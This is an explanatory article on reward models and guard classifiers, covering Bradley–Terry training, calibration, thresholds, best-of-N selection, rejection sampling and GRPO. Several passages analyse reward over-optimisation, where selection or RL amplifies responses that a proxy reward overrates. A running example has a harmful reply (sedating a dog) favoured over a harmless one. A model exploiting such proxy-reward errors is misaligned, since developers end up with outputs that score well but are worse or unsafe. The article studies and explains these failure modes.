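# Scalar reward models for best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning, compared with category classifiers

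## What a reward model and a category classifier each report

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score for the response's quality or safety. Developers of large language models use that score to pick the best of several responses to one prompt (best-of-N selection), and as the reward when they train a language model further by reinforcement learning. A category classifier takes the same text and returns labels such as "safe", "violent crime" or "self-harm". Companies often put a classifier between a chatbot and its users to block harmful text, and a classifier built for that purpose is called a guard model. Reward models and classifiers both evaluate responses written by another model, the generator. Papers on reinforcement learning usually call the generator a "policy", which can be confused with a safety policy, the written rules that define what counts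 as a violation in each category.

Suppose a user asks how to stop a neighbour's dog from barking all night, and the generator writes three responses. With invented but plausible numbers, the two tools might return this:

| Response | Reward score | Probability of "unsafe" | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: talk to the neighbour, keep a noise diary, then contact the council | 3.1 | 0.02 | none |
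| B: sympathy, no advice | 1.1 | 0.01 | none |
| C: slip the dog a sedative over the fence | 1.9 | 0.91 | non-violent illegal acts |

The reward model ranks A first. It also ranks C above B, which can happen when a model has learned mostly from people's preference for responses that answer the question. The classifier scores A and B almost the same, although only one of them is useful. It flags C and identifies the kind of harm.

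### Scores learned from pairs

Reward models usually learn from comparisons. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that people find it easier to choose the better of two responses than to write an ideal one. Each training example holds a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a less preferred response $y^-$. Either a human annotator or another AI model may choose between the responses.

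The reward model itself is typically a language model with a different last layer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, for example, took models of the GPT-3 design and added a scalar head, an output layer that turns the network's internal representation of the text into a single number. To train that number on comparisons, developers need a rule that converts two scores into a probability of preference. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) writes out in full. For two responses with scores $r_1$ and $r_2$,

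$$P(\text{1 preferred to 2}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2).$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 2 gives 0.88, and a deficit of 2 gives 0.12.

Training then adjusts the network to make the average of this loss small:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

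(Some authors, including Sun and van der Schaar, leave out the minus sign and maximise the expression.) The loss is 0.13 if the preferred response leads by 2, 0.69 if the scores tie, and 2.13 if the preferred response trails by 2. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score gap equals one minus the predicted probability of the preferred response winning, so a pair that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin contributes little. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

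### The constant that the loss cannot fix

Responses A and B in the table score 3.1 and 1.1, so the model gives A a probability of 0.88 of being preferred. If the two responses to another prompt, a question about a tax form, score −2 and −4, the gap is again 2, so the preference probability and the loss are the same. Adding 5.1 to both tax scores would make them 3.1 and 1.1, and nothing in the training data rules this out. B's higher score (1.1 against −2) therefore doesn't show that B, the useless reply about the dog, is better than the better tax answer.

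In general, let $c(x)$ be any number that depends on the prompt alone, and replace every score $r(x,y)$ by $r(x,y)+c(x)$. Then

$$\big[r(x,y^+)+c(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y^-)+c(x)\big] = r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-).$$

Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt has no effect on the difference between any two of those scores. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) explains that the Bradley–Terry loss, the accuracy on pairs and the ranking of responses to any one prompt therefore stay the same. In the classical setting, where any two items can be compared, statisticians remove the ambiguity with a single convention, such as making all the scores sum to zero. When only responses to the same prompt are compared, each prompt has its own undetermined constant. Gao and colleagues shifted each of their reward models so that the original generator's average score was 0, which makes different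 reward models easier to compare but still sets only one constant for the whole model.

The constants need not be random in practice. The same network scores every prompt, so whatever it has learned about prompts will show up in the scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how useful that information is. They took 378 prompts, with four responses each, from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They kept the 30 percent of all responses that a reward model scored highest, then subtracted from each score the model's average score on other responses to the same prompt, and selected again. The subtraction preserves every ranking within a prompt, but the average human rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six reward models in the main test, including the three trained on pairs. Their raw scores evidently contained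 some information about which prompts had better answers.

A minimum reward score chosen on one set of prompts may let through twice as many responses as intended on another. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30 percent of responses on one half of HelpSteer kept 46 to 60 percent on HelpSteer2, a successor dataset. Average human ratings on HelpSteer2 hardly differ from prompt to prompt, yet differences between prompts account for 34 to 64 percent of the variation in the six models' scores.

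Fixing the constants requires different data. If annotators give each response an absolute rating and the model learns to match it, adding an arbitrary constant to the scores raises the loss. In a controlled comparison on small models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that training on each prompt's average rating improved selection across prompts by about 0.12 points, although the model without this target ordered pairs slightly more accurately (76.1 against 75.3 percent correct). Annotators could also compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason to forbid this, and argues that such pairs can be easier to judge because their responses tend to differ more in quality.

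### Probabilities learned from labels

A classifier learns from labels on single responses. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses, built for a family of guard models. Each prompt or response has a safety level (safe, controversial or unsafe) and, if there is a problem, a category from the team's safety policy. Responses are also labelled for whether the generator refused. The team chose the labels by a vote among the outputs of several larger models and checked this method against a smaller set annotated by people. It then fine-tuned language models to generate the correct labels.

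Many guard models work like this, as language models that write "safe" or "unsafe" as their next word, and a probability can be read off from them. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, take the raw scores that the network gives to the two words, $z_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $z_{\text{safe}}$, and rescale them so that the two probabilities add up to one. With two labels this comes to

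$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \sigma(z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}}).$$

This is the same sigmoid as before, and the output is again one number. Some guard models return only that number. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) presents one, ResponseGuard, which screens a chatbot's answer sentence by sentence and gives only the probability that the answer is harmful. The number of outputs therefore doesn't reliably distinguish a classifier from a reward model. They differ in which scores are subtracted. Bradley–Terry training subtracts the scores of two responses to the same prompt, while a classifier subtracts the scores of two labels for the same response.

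The classifier's score has a fixed zero because adding a constant to every score changes the training loss. If the score for "unsafe" rose by 2 on every input, a response with a probability of 0.5 would move to 0.88. The loss on it would fall from 0.69 to 0.13 if the true label were "unsafe", but rise to 2.13 if it were "safe", so training on labelled examples of both kinds discourages the shift. The 0.91 for response C can therefore be interpreted by itself, while the reward score of 1.9 can only be interpreted by comparing it with other responses' scores.

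The fixed point still depends on the training set. The Qwen Team found that doubling the number of safe examples in an even mix of safe and unsafe ones moved some borderline cases from unsafe to safe. It used this effect to train stricter and looser versions of the classifier, then marked the examples on which they disagreed as controversial.

### From a probability to a decision

An operator picks a threshold $\tau$ and rejects any response whose probability of harm is at or above it. Precision is the share of rejected responses that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe responses that are rejected. If 50 of 1,000 responses are unsafe and the classifier rejects 60, 40 of them correctly, its precision is 40/60, or 0.67, and its recall is 40/50, or 0.80. With a lower threshold, it might reject 100 responses, including 47 of the unsafe ones, which raises recall to 0.94 but cuts precision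 to 0.47. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) treats $\tau$ as a sensitivity setting for this reason, since lowering it catches more borderline cases but raises more false alarms.

F1 folds the two into one figure, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

In the example, F1 falls from 0.73 to 0.63 as the threshold drops. Whether the lower threshold is worse depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm, which F1 does not measure.

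A classifier's F1 depends on the threshold used, which published comparisons can obscure. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, a set of safety tests in Southeast Asian languages, varied the threshold for two widely used guard models and found that F1 was highest at a threshold near 0.1, far from the customary 0.5. Qwen3Guard offers coarser control because its output is text. Its strict mode counts "controversial" as unsafe, and its loose mode counts it as safe. For the largest version, switching from strict to loose mode raises F1 from 68.9 to 82.8 percent on ToxicChat, a benchmark of user prompts, but lowers it from 91.4 to 76.0 percent on Aegis, another such benchmark. The Qwen Team attributes such reversals to differences in the benchmarks' safety policies, which mean that a cut-off that suits one benchmark can be too strict or too lax for another.

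Calibration is a separate property. A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies: among all verdicts that it gives with 90 percent confidence, 90 percent should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts $N$ verdicts into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the mismatch:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{mean confidence}(B_m)\,\big|.$$

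Liu and colleagues measured the calibration error of nine guard models on twelve datasets. The lowest average error was 11.4 percent for judging responses and 14.4 percent for judging prompts, and they regard anything above 10 percent as poor. The models they examined most closely were mostly overconfident, with a large share of verdicts given at above 90 percent confidence. A model with a high F1 can still be badly calibrated, because F1 depends only on which side of the threshold each case falls. On prompts written to trick a chatbot out of its safety training, WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8 percent with a calibration error of 34.9 percent. Tasawong and colleagues found that the three guard models they examined often gave near-certain verdicts on cases where human annotators could not agree. A probability around 0.5 would have reflected the disagreement better.

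Temperature scaling can partly correct a classifier's miscalibration after training. It divides the network's raw scores by a constant fitted on held-out examples, and Liu and colleagues found that it helped most with classifying responses. At a threshold of 0.5, it changes the confidence of a two-way verdict but not the verdict itself.

### Ranking, thresholding and training

When ranking several responses to one prompt, only the order of their scores matters. A reward model trained on pairs learns that order, and the unknown constant doesn't affect it. A threshold also requires a given score to mean the same thing on every prompt, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) advises an extra calibration step before using reward scores as a safety gate, a pass-or-reject check.

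Reinforcement learning uses the size of the score as well as the order, so two responses of different merit should receive clearly different rewards. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) argue that classifier probabilities work badly as rewards because they cluster near 0 and 1. They train their model on both safety labels and ordered pairs, aiming for a calibrated reward, where 70 percent of the responses that score 0.7 are good. A single network can therefore learn both kinds of output if its developers supply labels and ordered pairs.

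In each of these uses, the proxy reward is the score that someone optimises, and it only estimates the true reward, which is the quality they want. A classifier's probability also becomes a proxy once a generator is trained to lower it. Measuring true reward is expensive because it takes many human judgements, so in their experiments Gao and colleagues instead used scores from a large, trusted reward model as the "gold reward" and trained smaller proxy models to imitate them.

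Selecting or training on a proxy changes which responses come out, and researchers measure the size of that change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original generator gives response $y$ the probability $q(y)$ and the new procedure gives it $p(y)$, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as the new one concentrates on responses the old one rarely gave. Suppose the original generator produced A, B and C with equal probability, and training shifted that to 80 percent A and 10 percent each for B and C. The divergence would be 0.46 nats, or 1.10 if only A remained. It would also be 0.46 nats if training had shifted the generator to 80 percent C, the sedated dog, and 10 percent each for A and B.

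## Choosing the best of N responses by score

Best-of-N selection uses a reward model without changing the generator. The generator writes $N$ responses to one prompt, each drawn independently. The reward model scores all of them, and the system returns the one with the highest score and discards the rest:

$$y_{\text{returned}} = y_{k^*}, \qquad k^* = \arg\max_{k \le N} r(x, y_k).$$

If the generator writes each of the three replies about the barking dog a third of the time, then with $N = 4$ the user gets the sensible advice (score 3.1) whenever at least one draw produces it, which has probability $1-(2/3)^4 = 0.80$. The user gets the sedative (1.9) if no draw is the advice and at least one is the sedative, which has probability $(2/3)^4-(1/3)^4 = 0.19$. The user gets sympathy without advice (1.1) only if all four draws produce it, which has probability 0.01. Selection more than doubles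 the share of good answers, but it also makes the dangerous sedative reply fifteen times as likely as the harmless sympathy, although the two were equally likely at the start.

The same calculation works for any number of possible responses. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, show that if no two responses tie, best-of-N returns $y$ with probability

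$$F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N,$$

where $F(y)$ is the chance that a fresh response scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower.

The procedure can only return a response that the generator wrote, so if all $N$ responses are bad, it returns a bad one. Responses that the reward model badly overrates may be too rare to matter at small $N$, but Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that more draws can expose rarer scoring errors. If one response in a thousand is overrated enough to get the top score, best-of-16 returns such a response for 1.6 percent of requests and best-of-1,000 for 63 percent.

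### Keeping the winners as training data

Best-of-N requires generating and scoring N responses for every answer. Developers can instead do this extra computation once, during training, by fine-tuning the generator on the winning responses so that a single response later comes closer to what selection would have returned. This method is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) divides it into three steps: generating several candidates for each prompt, selecting those with the highest value of some scoring function, and fine-tuning on the selected set as if it were ordinary training text.

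Meta used this method for its Llama chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes several rounds of training. In each round, the latest model generated $K$ answers per prompt, and the best reward model available at the time selected one. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated candidates this way. Meta also used a reward model to select fine-tuning data for Llama 3, as described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

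The choice of reward model affects the performance of a generator fine-tuned on the responses it selects. *C2* (2026) compares two reward models that write out their reasoning before judging. Each picked the best of eight responses per prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter generator on each set of selected responses. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, the resulting generators had win rates of 42.1 and 39.9 percent. On the harder Arena-Hard, their win rates were 72.6 and 70.4 percent, in the same order. The reward model that led to the higher win rates took more than twice as long per example.

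Where a program can check the answer, recent training reports often use a pass mark instead of a learned score. For *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for robots and other physical agents, the developers drew four reasoning traces per question and discarded any whose final answer fell below a task-specific threshold on a verifiable reward. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on the remaining traces. *Marathoner* (2026) applies the idea to long computer tasks. A stronger model generated the attempts, and the 40,820 recorded attempts that passed every unit test became training data for a 9-billion-parameter model. A pass mark of this kind doesn't rank the responses that pass, so it can't identify which correct answer is clearer or safer.

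Fine-tuning on the selected responses can also fail. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) sampled eight responses for each of 6,000 prompts in a recommendation task and kept the first that ranked the right item at the top. Only 1,912 prompts produced such a response. After fine-tuning on these responses, the 8-billion-parameter model improved on development data, but its test score fell from 0.237 to 0.211. One possible reason is that the training set had too few hard cases, because prompts on which all eight responses failed were dropped.

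The highest-scoring response can also be used as the preferred side of a new training pair for a reward model, with either the lowest-scoring of the $N$ or a random loser as the rejected side. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* that a larger $N$ widens the score gap that the new reward model learns between good and mediocre responses, which makes each comparison more informative. But the winners then all come from near the top, so the data contain few comparisons among middling responses. Pukdee et al. recommend a larger $N$ when preference labels are the scarce resource and a smaller $N$ when response generation is.

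### Where the winner comes from

Raw scores have no common scale across prompts, so it helps to convert each score to its quantile $u$, the share of the generator's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. A response with $u = 0.99$ scores at least as high as 99 percent of those responses. If scores vary continuously, the quantile of a random response is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

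The winner of $N$ draws has a quantile below $u$ only if all $N$ draws do, which happens with probability $u^N$. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile:

$$p_N(u) = N u^{N-1}.$$

For $N = 1$ this is flat. As $N$ grows, it piles up against $u = 1$. The chance that the winner comes from the top 1 percent is $1 - 0.99^N$, or 47 percent at $N = 64$. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use this density to write the average true reward of best-of-N as

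$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du,$$

where $Q(u)$ is the average true reward of responses at quantile $u$. The reward model enters this formula only through the order in which it places the responses, so the undetermined constants of Bradley–Terry training do no harm here. If $Q$ rises all the way to $u = 1$, more draws always help. If it bends downwards near the top, true reward can start to fall at large $N$ even though the score keeps rising.

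The density also gives how often the selected response outscores a single response from the original generator. If one such response is added to the $N$ candidates, all $N+1$ draws are equally likely to have the highest score, so the added response scores highest with probability $1/(N+1)$, and best-of-N wins with probability $N/(N+1)$. Ties lower this figure, and Beirami and colleagues prove that it is an upper bound. This win rate is based on the reward model's scores, so a rate of 94 percent at $N = 16$ doesn't mean that people would prefer the selected response 94 percent of the time.

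### How far selection moves the responses

The KL divergence follows from the same density. In terms of quantiles, the original generator has density 1 and best-of-N has density $Nu^{N-1}$, so

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \ln\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du = \ln N + (N-1)\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \ln u \, du.$$

The last integral equals $-1/N$, which gives

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

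For $N = 16$ this is $2.773 - 0.938 \approx 1.84$ nats. It is 3.17 nats for $N = 64$ and 5.91 nats for $N = 1{,}000$.

The formula is exact only in the continuous case, where no single response has a positive probability and no two responses tie. A language model chooses among a finite number of texts, so the formula is an upper bound. Many papers treated it as exact until Beirami and colleagues proved otherwise. In the dog example, the formula gives 0.64 nats at $N = 4$, while the true divergence is 0.56. As $N$ grows, the true divergence levels off at 1.10, the divergence when the advice is always selected, but the formula's value keeps rising.

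The size of the formula's error depends on how often the generator produces the same response. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overstates the divergence by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$. With $\delta$ at one in a million, the error at $N = 64$ is below 0.01 nats. Long answers usually meet that condition because they can be worded in so many ways. Short factual answers may not. For the prompt "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found the formula already loose at an $N$ of about 20. Published comparisons that plot reward against this formula therefore overstate how far best-of-N moves from the original generator, which makes the method look slightly worse.

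### How many responses to draw

Each additional response raises the expected highest score by less than the one before. If a prompt's scores are normally distributed, the expected highest score, in standard deviations above the mean, is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, shown in the last column of this table.

| N | Winner's average quantile | Winners from the top 1% | KL bound (nats) | Expected top score |
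|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 4% | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 15% | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 47% | 3.17 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | over 99.9% | 5.91 | 3.24 |

Going from 4 responses to 16 raises the best score by 0.74 standard deviations with 12 more responses. Raising it by another 0.57 takes 48 more responses. The gain in true reward may be smaller or even negative.

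Computation grows in proportion to $N$, since the generator must generate every response and the reward model must score it. Delay also grows, though more slowly if the server can generate all $N$ responses at once. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, point out that a batch isn't complete until its longest response is finished, and that on a full server some responses must wait for others to finish.

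A fixed $N$ also uses as many draws on a simple question as on a difficult one. An alternative is to draw until a response scores above a threshold. If a share $w$ of the generator's responses would pass, this method takes $1/w$ draws on average, and Beirami and colleagues show that its divergence is $\ln(1/w)$ and its win rate is $1 - w/2$. At the divergence of best-of-16, 1.84 nats, it needs only about 6 draws on average but wins 92 percent of the time instead of 94. Compared with best-of-N, it gets more reward for the same number of draws but less for the same divergence. A threshold on the raw reward also has the problem that scores aren't comparable between prompts.

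Jacobson and colleagues avoid this by working with quantiles, and they limit the procedure to two batches, since drawing one response at a time would be slow. After the first batch, the system estimates the quantile $u$ of the best response so far. A second batch of $N_2$ responses would raise it by an expected

$$\frac{N_2}{N_2+1} - u + \frac{u^{N_2+1}}{N_2+1}.$$

With 16 more draws, the expected gain is 0.051 if the best response so far stands at 0.90, but less than 0.001 if it stands at 0.99. The system draws the second batch only if the expected gain outweighs the predicted computation and delay. It predicts the delay from how long the first batch took, so it stops sooner when the server is busy.

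Nobody knows $u$ exactly after a few draws, and a simple estimate from the first batch tends to be too high, which ends the search too early. Jacobson and colleagues correct the estimate with a model trained on other prompts. They tested the method in simulations with four generators, three reward models and two sets of prompts. With no penalty for delay, it needed 10 percent fewer responses to match the average quantile of best-of-40. Knowing $u$ exactly would have saved 25 percent, so estimation error eliminates much of the possible saving. When the penalty for a second of delay equaled that for 100 responses, the saving was 28 percent if delay was proportional to batch size and zero if it didn't depend on batch size. These results assume that server delays vary widely and that the first batch's delay predicts the second's well, which the researchers have yet to test on a live system.

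### How varied the responses should be

Choosing the best response can improve quality little if the candidates are almost the same. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, notes that the candidates from many text generators differ by only a word or two. The usual remedy is to raise the sampling temperature, a number that divides the generator's raw scores for each possible next word before they become probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes unlikely words more likely, which increases the variety of responses but lowers their average quality.

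Best-of-N can work with a lower average score because it keeps only the highest-scoring response. Meta found that the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3 when sampling 10 to 100 responses from a version of Llama 2-Chat already trained with reinforcement learning. That range may not suit another generator or reward model. The KL bound applies to divergence from the generator at the temperature used for sampling, so if that temperature is changed, divergence from the generator at its original temperature can exceed the bound.

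### Which reward model to use

Developers have usually compared reward models by pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. This average gives little weight to the top of the ranking, where best-of-N makes its selection. For example, a reward model that puts the worst 1 percent of responses at the very top and orders the rest correctly still has a pairwise accuracy of at least 98 percent, because only 2 percent of random pairs include one of those responses. Best-of-64 with this model returns one of them on 47 percent of requests.

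Defects this severe seem to be uncommon. Gui and colleagues looked for failures at the top of the ranking in 65 combinations of task and reward model, using public pools of 32 responses per prompt. They found few, all in code generation. Their measure of quality among the top-ranked responses predicted where limiting $N$ would help only about as well as ranking accuracy did. Pairwise accuracy is therefore a useful first filter, though we can't tell from pools of 32 what would happen at much larger $N$.

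Two benchmarks test selection more directly. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses real user prompts covering 37 kinds of request for help and 12 kinds of harm, with responses from 14 language models. GPT-4 graded the responses, and its preferences agreed with human annotators' on 75 percent of sampled helpfulness pairs and 78 percent of harmlessness pairs. Besides the usual pairs, RMB has a best-of-N test. Each item has one winner and several losers, and a reward model passes only if it scores the winner above all the losers.

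Models scored 17.5 percent lower on average on the best-of-N test than on pairwise comparisons, and the drop varied between models. On harmlessness, the reward model ArmoRM and the general-purpose model Gemini 1.5 Pro, acting as a judge, had almost the same pairwise accuracy (66.3 and 66.1 percent), but they scored 49.7 and 29.9 percent on the best-of-N test. Among the top ten models, the rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of −0.57, so a model that judges helpfulness well may judge harmlessness poorly.

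Zhou and colleagues tested whether RMB predicts results in use by having reward models pick the best of five responses on outside tests of knowledge, helpfulness and resistance to harmful requests. RMB's best-of-N ranking of the reward models generally matched their ranking on these tests better than its pairwise ranking did. The ranking from RewardBench, an older and widely used benchmark built on pairs, matched poorly.

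*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) succeeds RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, most of them real user questions that had not appeared in other tests. In five of its six subject areas, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25 percent rather than 50. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. The best reward model averaged 84.1 percent, but its scores ranged from 98.4 percent at spotting off-topic answers to 66.3 percent at checking precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

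The team then had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses from one generator on seven outside tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The models' average benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on these tests. The mathematics part of the benchmark was an especially good guide to results in mathematics and coding, so a developer with a narrow use would do better to look at the matching part than at the overall average. None of the seven tests measured safety. The 113 models also ranged from weak to strong, so the correlation is less helpful for choosing between two good ones.

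RewardBench 2 scores were a much weaker guide to results after reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same generator with 17 reward models. Those that scored from about 50 to 68 percent on the benchmark led to similar results, as long as they came from the same model family as the generator and had been trained on similar prompts. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did not meet these conditions, and the generators trained with them did markedly worse. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with results after reinforcement learning.

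## Using the score as a reinforcement-learning reward

Reinforcement learning uses the reward model's score to change the generator's weights, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually try to maximise this quantity, averaged over many prompts $x$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,q).$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the generator in training, with weights $\theta$, and $q$ is a frozen copy from before training. The first term is the expected reward. The second, scaled by $\beta$, penalises the generator for moving away from the frozen copy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model that also introduced a now common training method, describes such a penalty as the standard protection against over-optimising the reward model. Some developers leave it out, as *AgentMath* (2025) does to give the generator more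 room to explore when it learns mathematics.

For a fixed prompt, the distribution that maximises the objective is proportional to $q(y)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. The three replies about the barking dog start out equally likely and score 3.1 (advice), 1.1 (sympathy) and 1.9 (sedative). With $\beta = 1$, the ideal generator gives the advice 70 percent of the time, sympathy 9 percent and the sedative 21 percent. With $\beta = 0.5$, the shares are 90, 2 and 8 percent. Adding a constant to all three scores multiplies all three terms by the same factor, so the shares don't change. But doubling the scores has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a coefficient that suits one reward model may be much too weak for another.

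### One training step

Nobody can list every possible response and compute the ideal distribution directly, so training approaches it in many small steps. In the method from DeepSeekMath, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), each step runs as follows:

1. The current generator writes a group of responses to each prompt in a batch. DeepSeekMath used 64 per question.
2. The reward model scores each complete response.
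3. The training program converts each score into an advantage, a measure of how much better or worse the response did than the rest of its group.
4. The program adjusts the weights to make every token (a word or part of a word) in a response with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in a response with a negative advantage less likely. The KL penalty pulls the weights back towards the frozen copy.

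The next step starts from the updated generator. Developers who reuse one batch for several updates also clip the objective, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction.

For a group with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose four responses score 1, 2, 2 and 5. Their mean is 2.5 and their standard deviation is 1.5, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. (Some programs divide by $G-1$ instead of $G$ for the standard deviation, which makes the advantages slightly smaller.) If the reward model's constant for this prompt were 10 higher, the scores would be 11, 12, 12 and 15. The mean would rise to 12.5, but the standard deviation and the advantages would not change. DeepSeekMath points out that group-relative advantages therefore suit reward models trained on comparisons.

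An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), compares each score with a prediction from a value model, a second network trained alongside the generator and typically about as large. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves the memory and computation that a value model requires.

A response's advantage depends on which other responses are in its group. If the generator writes two sympathetic replies about the dog and two that recommend the sedative, the scores are 1.1, 1.1, 1.9 and 1.9. The sedative replies then get an advantage of +1, and the update makes them more likely. At the start of training, 17 percent of groups of four would contain both kinds of reply but no sensible advice. Groups that contain the advice mostly make the sedative replies less likely, so the advice eventually becomes the most likely reply, but only because the generator can already produce it.

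Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the score differences, so scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.05 give the same advantages as 1, 2, 2 and 5, even if the smaller differences are only noise. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that, with pass-or-fail rewards, the division also gives more weight to questions that the generator almost always or almost never answers correctly. If one response in 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.9, but if eight are correct, each correct response gets an advantage of 1. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a large open model, describes training on computer tasks with an objective that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

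If all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the reward. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trained an open 106-billion-parameter model. Amazon therefore dropped prompts that the generator already solved every time and, in most stages, prompts that it never solved.

### What changes compared with best-of-N

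Reinforcement learning, like rejection-sampling fine-tuning, does the extra sampling during training instead of at each request. DeepSeekMath trained on about 144,000 questions. One pass through them with 64 responses each takes about 9.2 million responses, as many as a best-of-64 service would generate for 144,000 requests, though training also needs compute for the weight updates.

The KL bound for best-of-N doesn't apply to training, because each step samples from a generator that earlier steps have shifted towards high scores. Suppose the reward model badly overrates one response in a thousand. Such a response would appear in about 6 percent of groups of 64. If the other 63 scores were equal, its advantage would be 7.9, and the update would make it much more likely to appear in later groups. Wahi notes that weight updates can also make such behaviour reusable across prompts.

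Sampling from the updated generator can also improve training. DeepSeekMath fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on correct responses from either the original model or the model as trained so far. Using the updated model's responses made little difference early in training but gave clearly better results later on both benchmarks. But as the generator changes, the reward model has to score responses less like those it was trained on. DeepSeekMath therefore also tried an iterative version that kept training the reward model on new responses mixed with 10 percent older data.

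### Adding several rewards

Developers often want a response to be helpful, safe, correct and short at the same time. The simplest approach is to multiply each reward by a weight and add them up:

$$r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_K r_K.$$

Each reward's influence depends on both its weight and how much it varies within a group. Suppose the four responses with quality scores of 1, 2, 2 and 5 also get a safety reward of 1 if safe and 0 if unsafe. Only the response with a quality score of 5 is unsafe, and both rewards have a weight of 1.

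| Quality | Safety | Advantage from quality alone | Advantage from the sum | Sum of separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.00 | −1.15 | −0.42 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.33 | −0.23 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.33 | −0.23 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.61 | −0.07 |

Adding the safety reward lowers the unsafe response's advantage only from 1.67 to 1.61. Quality dominates even though the weights are equal, because the quality scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the safety rewards 0.43. *Decomposer* (2026) warns more generally that a reward with high variance can dominate the sum whatever weights the developers intended.

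One remedy is to put the rewards on a common scale before combining them. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a language model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. A judge model gives each prediction 5 to 25 points, and for some predictions a program also checks correctness and returns 0 or 1. The developers rescaled the program's result to 0 or 25, then mixed the two rewards, giving the judge's score nine times the weight of the program's. Rescaling raised the value of a pass from 0.1 points to 2.5 in the combined reward, where the judge's score can make a difference of up to 18.

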